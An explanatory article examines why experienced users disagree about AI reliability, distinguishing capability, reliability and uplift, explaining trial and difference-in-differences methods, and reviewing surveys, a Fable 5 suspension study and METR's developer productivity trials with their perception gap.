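# Why experienced AI users disagree about how reliable the models are

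## What users disagree about and how AI assistance is tested

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text and computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. Many people now also use them as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, opening files and running programs with little human input. People who work with these tools every day, often in the same profession, give opposite accounts of whether they can rely on the results. Controlled studies have not settled the disagreement, since AI assistance made people faster or more accurate in some studies and slower or less accurate in others.

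One common description of the disagreement divides people by how much they use AI. In April 2026 Axios' *The three realities of AI* named three camps: power users, who run agents around the clock; doubters, who know AI mainly through glitchy chatbots and viral failures; and resisters, who understand the technology and want no part of it. Resisters mostly object for reasons other than reliability. On this account, the other two camps disagree because their exposure to AI differs. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Axios quotes, thinks many people formed their view in a single session with the free version of ChatGPT.

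Exposure cannot fully explain the disagreement, because regular users complain about reliability too. The largest body of testimony is in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had a version of Claude interview 80,508 of its users in 159 countries, then used Claude to sort the answers. Unreliability was the most common worry, raised by 26.7% of respondents, against 22.3% for jobs and the economy. In a wider count, which included everyone who discussed the subject anywhere in the interview, 37% said that unreliable answers get in the way of good decisions, while 22% said that AI helps them decide. Most people in both groups spoke from experience (79% and 88%, respectively). Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliable output themselves, but lawyers also reported the highest rate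 of actual benefit to their decisions.

The interviewees had already found enough value in Claude to keep using it, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their worries. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how common disappointment is among people in general. They are better evidence that the same person often both relies on AI and complains about it.

Programmers also disagree about how accurate AI tools are, even though many use them daily. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 47.1% of respondents used AI tools daily, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 20% of veteran developers were highly distrustful and 3% highly trusting. Those answers concern the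 models of 2025. Daily use of agents at work has since grown, reaching 37% in April 2026, up from 14% a year earlier, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). Still, in a smaller survey described in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 38% of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 47% of weekly users. Using AI may build trust, or people who distrust AI may use it less; the survey doesn't show which.

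Experienced programmers who use AI heavily can disagree widely about how reliable it is. *Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) is by a veteran developer and early adopter who has spent four years building with AI. Ewerlöf accepts that AI has made code much cheaper to write, but argues that most of the cost of software lies in maintaining, securing and scaling it. In Ewerlöf's experience, models cannot yet be trusted even to write code that does what it is supposed to do. Ewerlöf suspects that the people most confident in AI-written code do not read it. Developers may skip reading the code for a personal tool or a prototype, but in finance, healthcare or aviation someone has to understand it and answer for it.

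The programmer Avdi, in *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, is also a veteran and by his own account came to AI reluctantly. He reports that in the past year he delivered more code than he had ever thought possible, and he counts much of it among the most robust and elegant of his career. The work included fixes to longstanding bugs and large reorganisations of existing code. What baffles him is other developers' assumption that none of this can work. (He also discloses that he is building a course on coding with agents, so he has a commercial interest in being right.)

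Neither Ewerlöf nor Avdi measured anything, and they contradict each other on whether a model can write decent code. In practice they are closer than their titles suggest. Like Ewerlöf, Avdi reviews code before shipping it, and he also tests it and sets up automatic checks that block substandard work. Ewerlöf is judging the model's raw output, while Avdi is judging what he delivers after review and testing. People arguing about reliability often confuse the two.

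### Capability, reliability and uplift

Someone who says that AI "works" may mean that a model can do the task, that it does the task nearly every time, or that a person is better off for using it.

Suppose an employee photographs a month's paper receipts and asks a model to list the dates and amounts for her expense claim. Capability is what a system can do at its best, or on average in a test, however often it fails. The model has the capability if it can produce a correct list. Reliability is how dependably the system gives acceptable results on a stated kind of task. The model might, for example, get nine lists in ten right and misread an amount in the tenth. Reliability also includes consistency, so a model that returns two different totals for the same photographs is unreliable even if one of them is correct. Uplift is the change in the employee's own results that the model causes,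 compared with having no model or a different one.

How much uplift a model gives depends on more than its reliability. Say the list takes 30 minutes by hand and 2 minutes with the model. About one month in ten she finds an error and redoes the whole list by hand, which adds 3 minutes on average. She paid by company card, so she can check the total against her card statement in 3 minutes. She spends 8 minutes on average (2 + 3 + 3) and saves 22. A colleague who paid in cash has no statement and must check every line against its receipt, which takes 25 minutes. He spends 30 minutes on average (2 + 25 + 3) and saves nothing. Both can be truthful when she calls the model a great help and he calls it useless, even though the model and its error rate are the same for both. The difference comes from the time and skill needed to verify an AI result. He could skip the check and save 28 minutes a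 month, but he would then file a wrong claim about once in ten months. That would be overreliance, which means accepting output that he should have checked.

*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a data analysis that Luu gave to agents in 2026. Every part he looked at and had not yet corrected was wrong. He kept correcting the agents and letting them continue, and got an acceptable analysis with about five minutes of his own time. He guesses that the job would once have taken two days. If his estimate is even roughly right, the agents were very unreliable but still saved a great deal of time, at least for a user who could recognise the errors.

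The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute has used it for the help that AI might give to people who want to do harm. Some writers reserve it for improvements, but judging whether users are better off means counting losses too, so uplift can be negative.

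Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, measure a model's capability, and repeated runs of the same problems give some idea of its reliability. Benchmarks don't involve users, so researchers have to study people at work to measure uplift, which is how much the model helps them.

### Randomized trials

Simply comparing AI users with non-users can't show how much AI helps, because the two groups differ in other ways. The users may be more skilled or more motivated, or their work may be better suited to AI. The distortion caused by such differences in people or tasks is called a selection effect.

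A randomized controlled trial removes the problem by randomly assigning participants to work with or without AI. The researchers choose an outcome in advance, such as minutes per task, and compare the two groups' averages at the end. Because the assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance apart from their access to AI, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow. Strictly, the trial measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, because some participants with access will ignore it and some without it may open a chatbot on their phones. Both usually pull the measured difference towards zero.

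Researchers can randomly assign AI access by person or by task. When they assign it by person, each participant has AI for the whole study or not at all. The result then covers whole working weeks, including new habits and changes in the work people choose to take on. But people differ so much in speed and skill that such a trial may need hundreds of participants or more. When researchers assign AI by task, each participant does some tasks with it and some without, chosen at random. Differences in skill largely cancel out because each person works under both conditions, and a small group can supply hundreds of observations. But effects can carry over between tasks. Participants may use in one task what they learned from the model in another, and the comparison misses slow effects, such as a gradual gain or loss of skill, because they influence both kinds of task.

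Two much-cited results on programming come from these two designs. *Vibe Coding*, a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), presents both. In field experiments in 2022 and 2023, Cui and colleagues assigned access to GitHub Copilot, then a code-completion tool, by developer and found 26% more completed tasks per week. The evaluator METR assigned AI use by task and found that developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Both results are out of date as measurements of AI, since the models are several generations old. They also measure different things, tasks completed per week and time per task. Someone who runs two agents at once can take longer over each task and still finish more in a week.

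A trial therefore supports a claim only about how much access to a particular model changed a particular outcome, for the people studied, on the task they were given, over the period measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state their findings in roughly those terms, and treats broader claims as needing further evidence. It also recommends that new claims about AI meet a p-value threshold of 0.005, which is stricter than the customary 0.05. One reason for caution is that when social and behavioural scientists repeat a study with new participants, the effect is typically less than half as large as in the original.

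### Difference-in-differences

Employers often introduce AI without randomly choosing who gets it. Researchers can still learn something about its effect by comparing a group that gets the tool with a similar group that does not. Suppose an insurer gives an AI assistant to its Leeds office in June but not to its York office. The table shows invented figures for the average number of claims a clerk settles per day.

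| Office | Before June | After June |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds (AI from June) | 20 | 26 |
| York (no AI) | 24 | 27 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the unaffected group (York) from the change in the affected one (Leeds): (26 − 20) − (27 − 24) = 3 claims per clerk per day. If we compared the two offices only after June, AI would seem slightly harmful, since Leeds is one claim behind. If we compared Leeds only with its own past, we would attribute all six extra claims to AI, even though York gained three without it, perhaps because summer claims are simpler.

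The answer assumes that Leeds would also have gained three claims without the assistant, which nobody can observe. This is more believable if researchers look further back and find that the two offices' numbers rose and fell together for the previous two years, which makes York a reasonable stand-in for Leeds without AI. The assumption fails if Leeds got a new manager in June, or if the insurer chose Leeds because its clerks were already speeding up. But the method can follow thousands of people in their ordinary jobs for months or years, which few trials do.

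Neither design protects against a badly chosen outcome measure. The number of claims settled per day is easy to count, but it would also rise if clerks began approving claims without reading them.

### What an average can hide

If a trial finds that AI saves zero minutes per task on average, the AI may have made no difference to anyone. It may also have saved 20 minutes on every letter and added 20 minutes to every tax calculation, in a study with equal numbers of each. In that case, a participant who mostly writes letters and one who mostly calculates tax would give opposite but accurate reports of the same model.

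A trial cannot directly observe how much AI helps an individual, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without it. Researchers can only compare average effects within smaller groups, such as beginners and veterans, and precision falls quickly as the groups shrink. If a trial of 400 participants estimates the overall effect to within 5 percentage points, it estimates the effect in each half of 200 to within about 7, and the difference between the halves to within about 10. Estimating that difference to within 5 points would take 1,600 participants. Many studies of AI assistance are much smaller than that, so a finding of no difference between two kinds of user often rules out only a very large difference.

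Users may disagree because they are describing different models, with critics judging by older or weaker ones. They may misjudge how much time the models save them. They may also be giving the models different tasks, and AI can do one task well and another badly even if a person would find them equally hard. Or they may hold similar results to different standards, because an error that one user catches in a minute could lose another a client.

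## The view that critics judge by older or weaker models

In an April 2026 post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave two reasons for what he saw as a growing gap in how people understand AI's abilities. The first is that many people judge by free or outdated models. The second is that the newest models have improved most in technical work such as programming, mathematics and research, so even someone who pays for the best one may notice little change in the answers to everyday questions.

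### Karpathy's argument

Karpathy's example of an outdated model is ChatGPT's voice mode. People share videos of it failing at simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash, and laugh at AI in general. Simon Willison, a programmer, points out that voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model than people assume. In April 2026 it still gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. Willison thinks people expect an AI they can talk with to be the smartest one, so they can easily judge by an old model without knowing it.

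Most ChatGPT users also don't pay for it. According to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, OpenAI counts more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen. Far fewer people run coding agents. Among Americans, the most common use of a chatbot is still basic search.

The argument about technical work depends on how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. This works well for code, because a program can check whether it passes tests, but nobody has a comparable test for a good condolence letter. In a November 2025 passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that a model can practise a task this way only if it can start afresh, make many attempts, and get an automatic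 score for each one. Karpathy adds that technical work is also worth more to business customers, so AI companies put most of their people on improving it.

The same property also helps an agent while it works. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used an agent to speed up Liquid, software that Shopify maintains for building web pages. Willison reports that the agent ran about 120 experiments, with 974 tests available to catch anything it broke, and that Liquid ended up 53% faster on its speed benchmark. Someone who asks for career advice has no comparable way to check the answer.

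The argument about outdated models mostly doesn't apply to experienced users, because a person who runs a paid agent every day is not judging by a free chatbot. The argument about technical work does apply to them. A programmer and a speechwriter can use the same paid model all day, and the programmer will probably have seen much larger improvements over the past year.

Karpathy's argument explains why recent progress impresses some users more than others, but not whose work the models do more reliably. A model that has improved enormously at rewriting software may still break something in one attempt out of five, yet it may get a restaurant's opening hours right nearly every time despite having barely improved at finding them. The argument also can't explain why Ewerlöf and Avdi disagree, since both are veteran programmers who build with AI.

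Experienced users can hold outdated opinions too, if they formed them on last year's models and haven't updated them. Karpathy's assessments changed quickly. In October 2025 he said he had found coding agents "net unhelpful" on nanochat, his small ChatGPT-style system, because they kept misreading its unusual code as the more typical code they had seen in training. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The two remarks are about different work, so they aren't a clean before-and-after comparison. Still, a programmer who gave up on agents in October 2025 and never went back would be judging by tools that Karpathy had also dismissed.

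Evaluations since April fit the argument about technical work. In November METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR also spent 11 weeks assessing research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found the company's models improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Lorica cautions that much of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it's unclear how far the finding applies to more complex work. Evaluators, like the people who train the models, need tasks they can score. The evidence of fast progress on checkable tasks is good, but progress elsewhere may appear slower partly because it is measured less.

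### What the public and Anthropic's staff report

If better models explain the disagreement, people who work at an AI company should report much larger benefits than the public does. In August 2026 Anthropic asked US adults and its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26% of the US adults who use AI in their jobs think it cuts the time for a task by at least three quarters, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. It also reports that 39% of US adults and 91% of staff think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

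US adults and Anthropic's staff have similar views of what AI can do now, according to a detailed Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The survey listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. People who judge by an outdated model would be expected to underrate today's AI, but US adults as a group apparently don't. They differ from Anthropic's staff in how much they gain from AI at work.

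That agreement may be weaker than it looks. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of US adults answered "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out, which may have excluded the people least familiar with AI. Other respondents may have rated AI highly because of what they had read in the news. The 10,980 respondents came from an opt-in online panel. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but they acknowledge that weighting may not correct every difference.

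Several things besides the model could produce the gap between 26% and 59%. Anthropic's staff build and use the newest AI every day, so they have more practice as well as better tools. They also do different jobs. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 and found that reported time savings rise steeply with education, income and seniority and vary widely between industries. Only 9% of workers said that AI saves them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. An AI company employs many people of the kind who report large savings, so its staff would probably be ahead of the public even if everyone used the same model. (Part of that advantage may come from the model after all, since people who earn more can more easily pay for a good one.)

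Anthropic's staff also have an interest in believing that their product works. Both percentages come from people's own estimates, which can differ greatly from the time they actually save. Unlike a survey, a study that changes only the model can separate the model's effect from these other causes.

### Two models on one research task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot trial in which every participant tried to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, or Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that February. Participants had eight hours of active working time.

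Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because assignment was random, a selection effect can't explain the difference.

Giving everyone a model also avoided a problem with METR's trials comparing work with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers stayed out of the most recent trial because they did not want to work without AI. But because everyone had a model, the pilot measures only the advantage of one model over another, not how long the job would take without AI.

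When progress slows over the day, a 1.8-fold speed-up can reflect only a small improvement in the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that the script initially takes 60 minutes to run. People with the older model cut that to 31 minutes after 4.4 hours of work and to 30 minutes after eight. If people with the newer model reach 30 minutes after 4.4 hours, they count as 1.8 times faster, though their script's run time is only one minute shorter at that point.

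The task is also close to ideal for a current model, because an agent can measure the running time after every change, as it could with Liquid. The pilot therefore suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal for work with a measurable target, but it can't show how much it matters for drafting a contract or deciding what software to build. METR presents the trial as a test of its method, in a note that had less review than its full research posts. The figure of 1.8 is a first estimate from one task, and there's no good reason to apply it to a whole job.

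### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A US export control directive unintentionally created a test of Fable 5 on ordinary work. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. The directive forced the company to suspend access on 12 June, and no customer could use the model again until 1 July. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared the same developers' work with and without Fable 5. During the suspension, the developers mostly used Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

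Hua followed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that someone must accept, or merge, before they take effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can add a line that names the model, and some developers include this line in the pull request's public description. Hua used these lines to identify 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. Hua then checked whether each pull request was merged within seven days.

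The method is difference-in-differences, but with four periods instead of two:

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Share of the 297 users' pull requests that named Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before release (26 May to 9 June) | Not yet released | – |
| Release (9 to 12 June) | Available | 82.3% |
| Suspension (12 June to 1 July) | Unavailable | 0.9% |
| After its return (2 to 15 July) | Available | 26.9% |

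Hua fitted this equation to the pull requests:

Y = α + γ + β₀P0 + β₁P1 + β₃P3 + ε

Y is 1 if someone merged the pull request within seven days and 0 otherwise. Each developer has a separate α, which accounts for lasting differences between people, such as a habit of merging almost everything. Each calendar day has a separate γ, which accounts for whatever affected all developers that day, such as a public holiday. For the Fable 5 users' pull requests, P0 is 1 before the release, P1 is 1 on the release days, and P3 is 1 after the return. Each is 0 otherwise. The suspension has no term because it is the baseline. ε is the variation the other terms don't explain.

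β₁ is therefore the amount by which the Fable 5 users' merge rate in the release days exceeded their rate in the suspension, after subtracting the change among the comparison developers over the same dates. β₃ is the same quantity for July. Hua's main estimate is the average of the two, (β₁ + β₃)/2. It came to 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Access to Fable 5 may have made no difference at all, and it's unlikely to have added more than about four merged pull requests per hundred.

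β₀ gives a partial check on the method's assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed in step. It compares the weeks before the release with the suspension, and nobody had Fable 5 in either, so it should be close to zero. It came to −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger in size than the estimated effect of Fable 5. The study could have detected a large effect, but it can't tell a gain of one or two points from ordinary drift.

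Developers also didn't use Fable 5 for everything when they had it. Averaged over the two periods with access, its share of their pull requests was 54 percentage points higher than during the suspension. Hua scaled the result to allow for this and estimated a gain of 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0) per pull request that used Fable 5. However, the published figures imply a gain of about 0.7 points in the release days, when developers used Fable 5 for most of these pull requests, and about 2.2 points in July, when they used it for about a quarter. If Fable 5 were producing the gain, the gain should be larger in the release days. The intervals are so wide that this pattern may well be chance.

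The study's main weakness is its outcome measure, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already had a merge rate of 92.7%, so even a perfect model could have added only 7.3 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% of their own, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical pull request was merged less than half an hour after it was opened. A merge in this study therefore mostly means the developer was satisfied. The merge rate would stay the same if Fable 5 wrote the same change in half the time or made it easier to maintain. The numbers also fit Ewerlöf's suspicion that confident users don't read AI-written code, although a developer can read a short change properly in half an hour.

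Hua therefore measured outcomes with more room to change. Developers merge about three quarters of their pull requests within an hour, and access to Fable 5 changed that share by 0.0 percentage points (−5.8 to +5.8). Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five other upgrades to Claude models in 2026, comparing the week before each release with the week after. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, where scores were available. The merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points (−1.9 to +0.2). The share of pull requests that failed an automated check, which doesn't depend on the author's opinion, changed by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0). In a slightly larger set of six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%). These developers chose when to switch, so the comparison is less secure than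 the one around the suspension, but the intervals are narrower.

All these results come from pull requests that name the model in their description, and only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests do. When Hua repeated the suspension analysis on all the pull requests the same developers had opened, the estimate was 0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). But Fable 5 accounted for just 14% of that work in the release days and 2% in July, so even a substantial benefit would barely affect the estimate.

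Hua attributes this to developers mostly giving agents tasks that the older model could already do. In an earlier survey at Anthropic, more than half of the engineers and researchers said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work, and they tended to hand over tasks that were easy to check. The developers in the upgrade comparison also don't seem to have become more ambitious with a new model, at least in the first week, since their descriptions were about as long as before and mentioned about as many files. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, similarly finds after heavy use that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

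### How much a difference in models can explain

METR's result and Hua's are compatible. METR compared models that came out four months apart, while Opus 4.8 came out only 12 days before Fable 5. METR timed people on a demanding problem where further speed gains were always possible, while Hua counted whether developers accepted changes that were mostly routine. A stronger model can nearly halve the time needed for the demanding problem yet make no visible difference to a small bug fix that both models get right.

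Hua's data also show that people can easily mistake differences between users for differences between models. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5, so the weaker model looked better. Comparing only pull requests by the same developer in the same project shrank the gap from 2.6 points to 0.9, which could easily be chance. In the suspension data, about 42% of the variation in merging was between developers, a figure that includes differences in their projects and reviewing habits. Two programmers' success rates may therefore differ more because of the programmers and their projects than because of the models they use.

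The age and quality of the model probably explain much of the disagreement between the general public and heavy users, although the expectations survey can't separate their effects from those of differences in jobs and skill. They may also explain why a professional who last tried an agent in the autumn of 2025 disagrees with a colleague who uses one now. Hua's results suggest that the model explains little of the disagreement between two programmers who both use recent models for routine work, at least as measured by how often they accept its code. The choice of model matters more if one of them regularly takes on long or difficult problems.

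Giving every critic the newest model would not end the complaints. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

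## The view that users misjudge their own gains

Most claims about how much AI helps come from the people who use it, and they have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. Users who guess wrong can sincerely recommend a tool that slows them down. The perception gap is the difference between the gain users believe they got from AI and the gain researchers measured.

The best evidence that users misjudge their own gains comes from METR's early 2025 trial, in which programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

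### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

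Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, each taking no more than about two hours. For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. In studies that count finished tasks, AI can appear to help merely because developers split the same work into more pieces. Listing the tasks beforehand prevented this.

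The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with permission to use AI and 110 without. METR paid them $150 an hour. They usually recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. When the coin flip allowed AI, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. The table shows the average answers, where a negative number means AI saves time.

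| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

By the end, the developers had done about half of their tasks with AI and half without, so they were better placed than most users to compare the two. They were still wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower, and their average error was about 40 percentage points. Their estimates were otherwise reasonably good, since the tasks they expected to be long mostly were (the correlation between forecast and actual time was about 0.6 with and without AI).

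Becker and colleagues estimated that difference with this equation:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, used as a measure of the task's difficulty. α is a constant, δ measures how strongly the actual time follows the forecast, and ε is again the unexplained variation. The change in time is e^β − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Including the forecast matters because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest. In the raw averages, the AI tasks took 34% longer, and adjusting for difficulty reduces this to 19%.

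### Why AI cost these developers time

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown among developers using AI and identified five as likely. One was the developers' over-optimism about AI, because a developer who knew that it was slowing the work down could have stopped using it.

The other four likely causes concern how poorly the models suited these projects. The developers already knew the code very well, and AI slowed them more on tasks they considered themselves expert in. The projects were large and complicated, and the models sometimes changed parts unrelated to the request. The models also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as that an odd-looking line had to stay because older software depended on it. Finally, the output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a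 problem with AI before discarding it all and writing the code by hand. In the recordings, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on AI tasks, and waiting for it took another 4%.

For nine possible causes, the evidence was mixed or missing. One is that AI tempted developers to do more than the task required, in which case the extra time would have produced something. METR's Kwa (2026) reanalysed the ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without access to AI, and found that they added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines of code when they had access. The extra lines may be extra features or just wordier code. But developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than those who said it hadn't, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the slowdown.

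Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six causes. The developers mostly used the best models then available, and the researchers found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. Misreported times don't explain the slowdown either. On tasks with both measures, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' own reports and 25% by the length of the recordings. The developers apparently knew how long each task had taken but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI.

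The trial was too small to test 20 causes separately, as its authors acknowledge, so the list is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as an explanation.

### Why it may have felt faster

Domenic Denicola, one of the 16 developers, later published an account of taking part. He maintains jsdom, a project of over a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. He worked through 19 tasks over about a month of weekends and used AI on nine of them.

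Several of the AI tasks involved writing large numbers of similar tests. The agent kept ignoring the project's conventions, despite many examples in neighbouring folders, so Denicola kept refining his instructions. Eventually the agent would produce three or four tests in a row that needed no changes. Then it would go wrong, often in bizarre ways, and he would have to start a new session. Trying to make the agent do all the work turned the task into a game, which he enjoyed more than typing near-identical code, but he doesn't think it was faster. One set of tests that he had expected to finish in an hour took four hours and 20 minutes. (He warns against reading much into single tasks, since he also misjudged tasks without AI, including a bug fix that took 6 minutes instead of 20.)

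Denicola finds the overall result unsurprising in retrospect. His notes on the AI tasks are full of missteps that wasted time, whereas without AI he just wrote code he understood well.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, another participant, Ruby, recalls often opening Facebook or X while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished, losing much of the time that AI had saved. Ruby adds that this happened much less during the trial. Still, the recordings show somewhat more idle time when developers could use AI. People may not count such pauses when they remember how long the work took.

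People may also mistake easier work for faster work. Some developers told the researchers that AI made the work less tiring, though others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which could be reasonable even if it slowed them down, since they might find it more pleasant. This explanation is a guess based on a few people's recollections. Nate Rush, who co-authored the study, acknowledges in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that it does not fully address why the gap exists.

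### Objections to the trial

The study had only 16 participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. That implies a p-value of about 0.03, which would not meet the 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims. The calculation also treats the 246 tasks as separate observations, although each developer contributed many of them.

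The evidence for the perception gap is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. Even if AI slowed these developers by only 2%, the bottom of the interval, their belief that it had saved them 20% would still have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

Critics also point out that many of the developers were new to the tool. Only 44% had used Cursor before, though 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Kwa thinks inexperience partly explains why they misjudged its effect. But developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours did work faster with AI. That may mean the skill takes a long time to learn, or that this developer had become slower without AI, but one person's results can't show which. Denicola, who had little experience with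 agents, doubts that inexperience mattered much. He thinks agent mode is easy to learn, and attributes the slowdown to the size of the projects, the developers' familiarity with them and the models' unreliability.

The most serious objection is that the models are old. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, when Claude Code had just been released as a preview. The finding about self-assessment may hold even if the 19% figure doesn't, because users of a better model still can't see how long the work would have taken without it. But if AI now saves a lot of time, users who say so will at least be right that it helps, even if they misjudge how much.

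### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using nearly the same design and newer tools. Becker and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in a wider range of projects, some of them small or new. During 2025, open-source developers increasingly adopted agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

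With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) prints these estimates as −18% and −4% because they are changes in completion time, and some people summarizing them have misread the minus signs as slowdowns. Others have overstated the improvement, and Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the follow-up as evidence of an 18% productivity boost. The 18% estimate comes from ten developers, and both intervals include zero effect.

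METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. Some developers stayed out of the trial because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

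An invented example shows how much withheld tasks could matter. Suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks, each of which takes an hour without AI. They submit 70 to the trial, and AI saves 5% of the time on those. They withhold the other 30, on which AI would save 80%.

| | Tasks | Saving per task | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 70 | 5% | 3.5 |
| Withheld | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| All | 100 | 27.5% | 27.5 |

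The trial measures a saving of 5%, while the true saving is 27.5%. Random assignment can't correct the difference, because it happens after the developers have decided what to submit. Recruiting more people who behave the same way would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

However, developers withhold tasks on which they expect AI to save a lot of time, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. If AI saved nothing on the 30 withheld tasks, the true saving would be 3.5%, slightly less than the trial measured. But even if the developers are wrong about the 80%, METR's conclusion that the trial understates the saving holds as long as AI helps more with the withheld tasks than with the submitted ones. That seems likely, since people who use agents every day should have some idea of which jobs agents do well. It is much harder to say how far the trial understates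 the saving.

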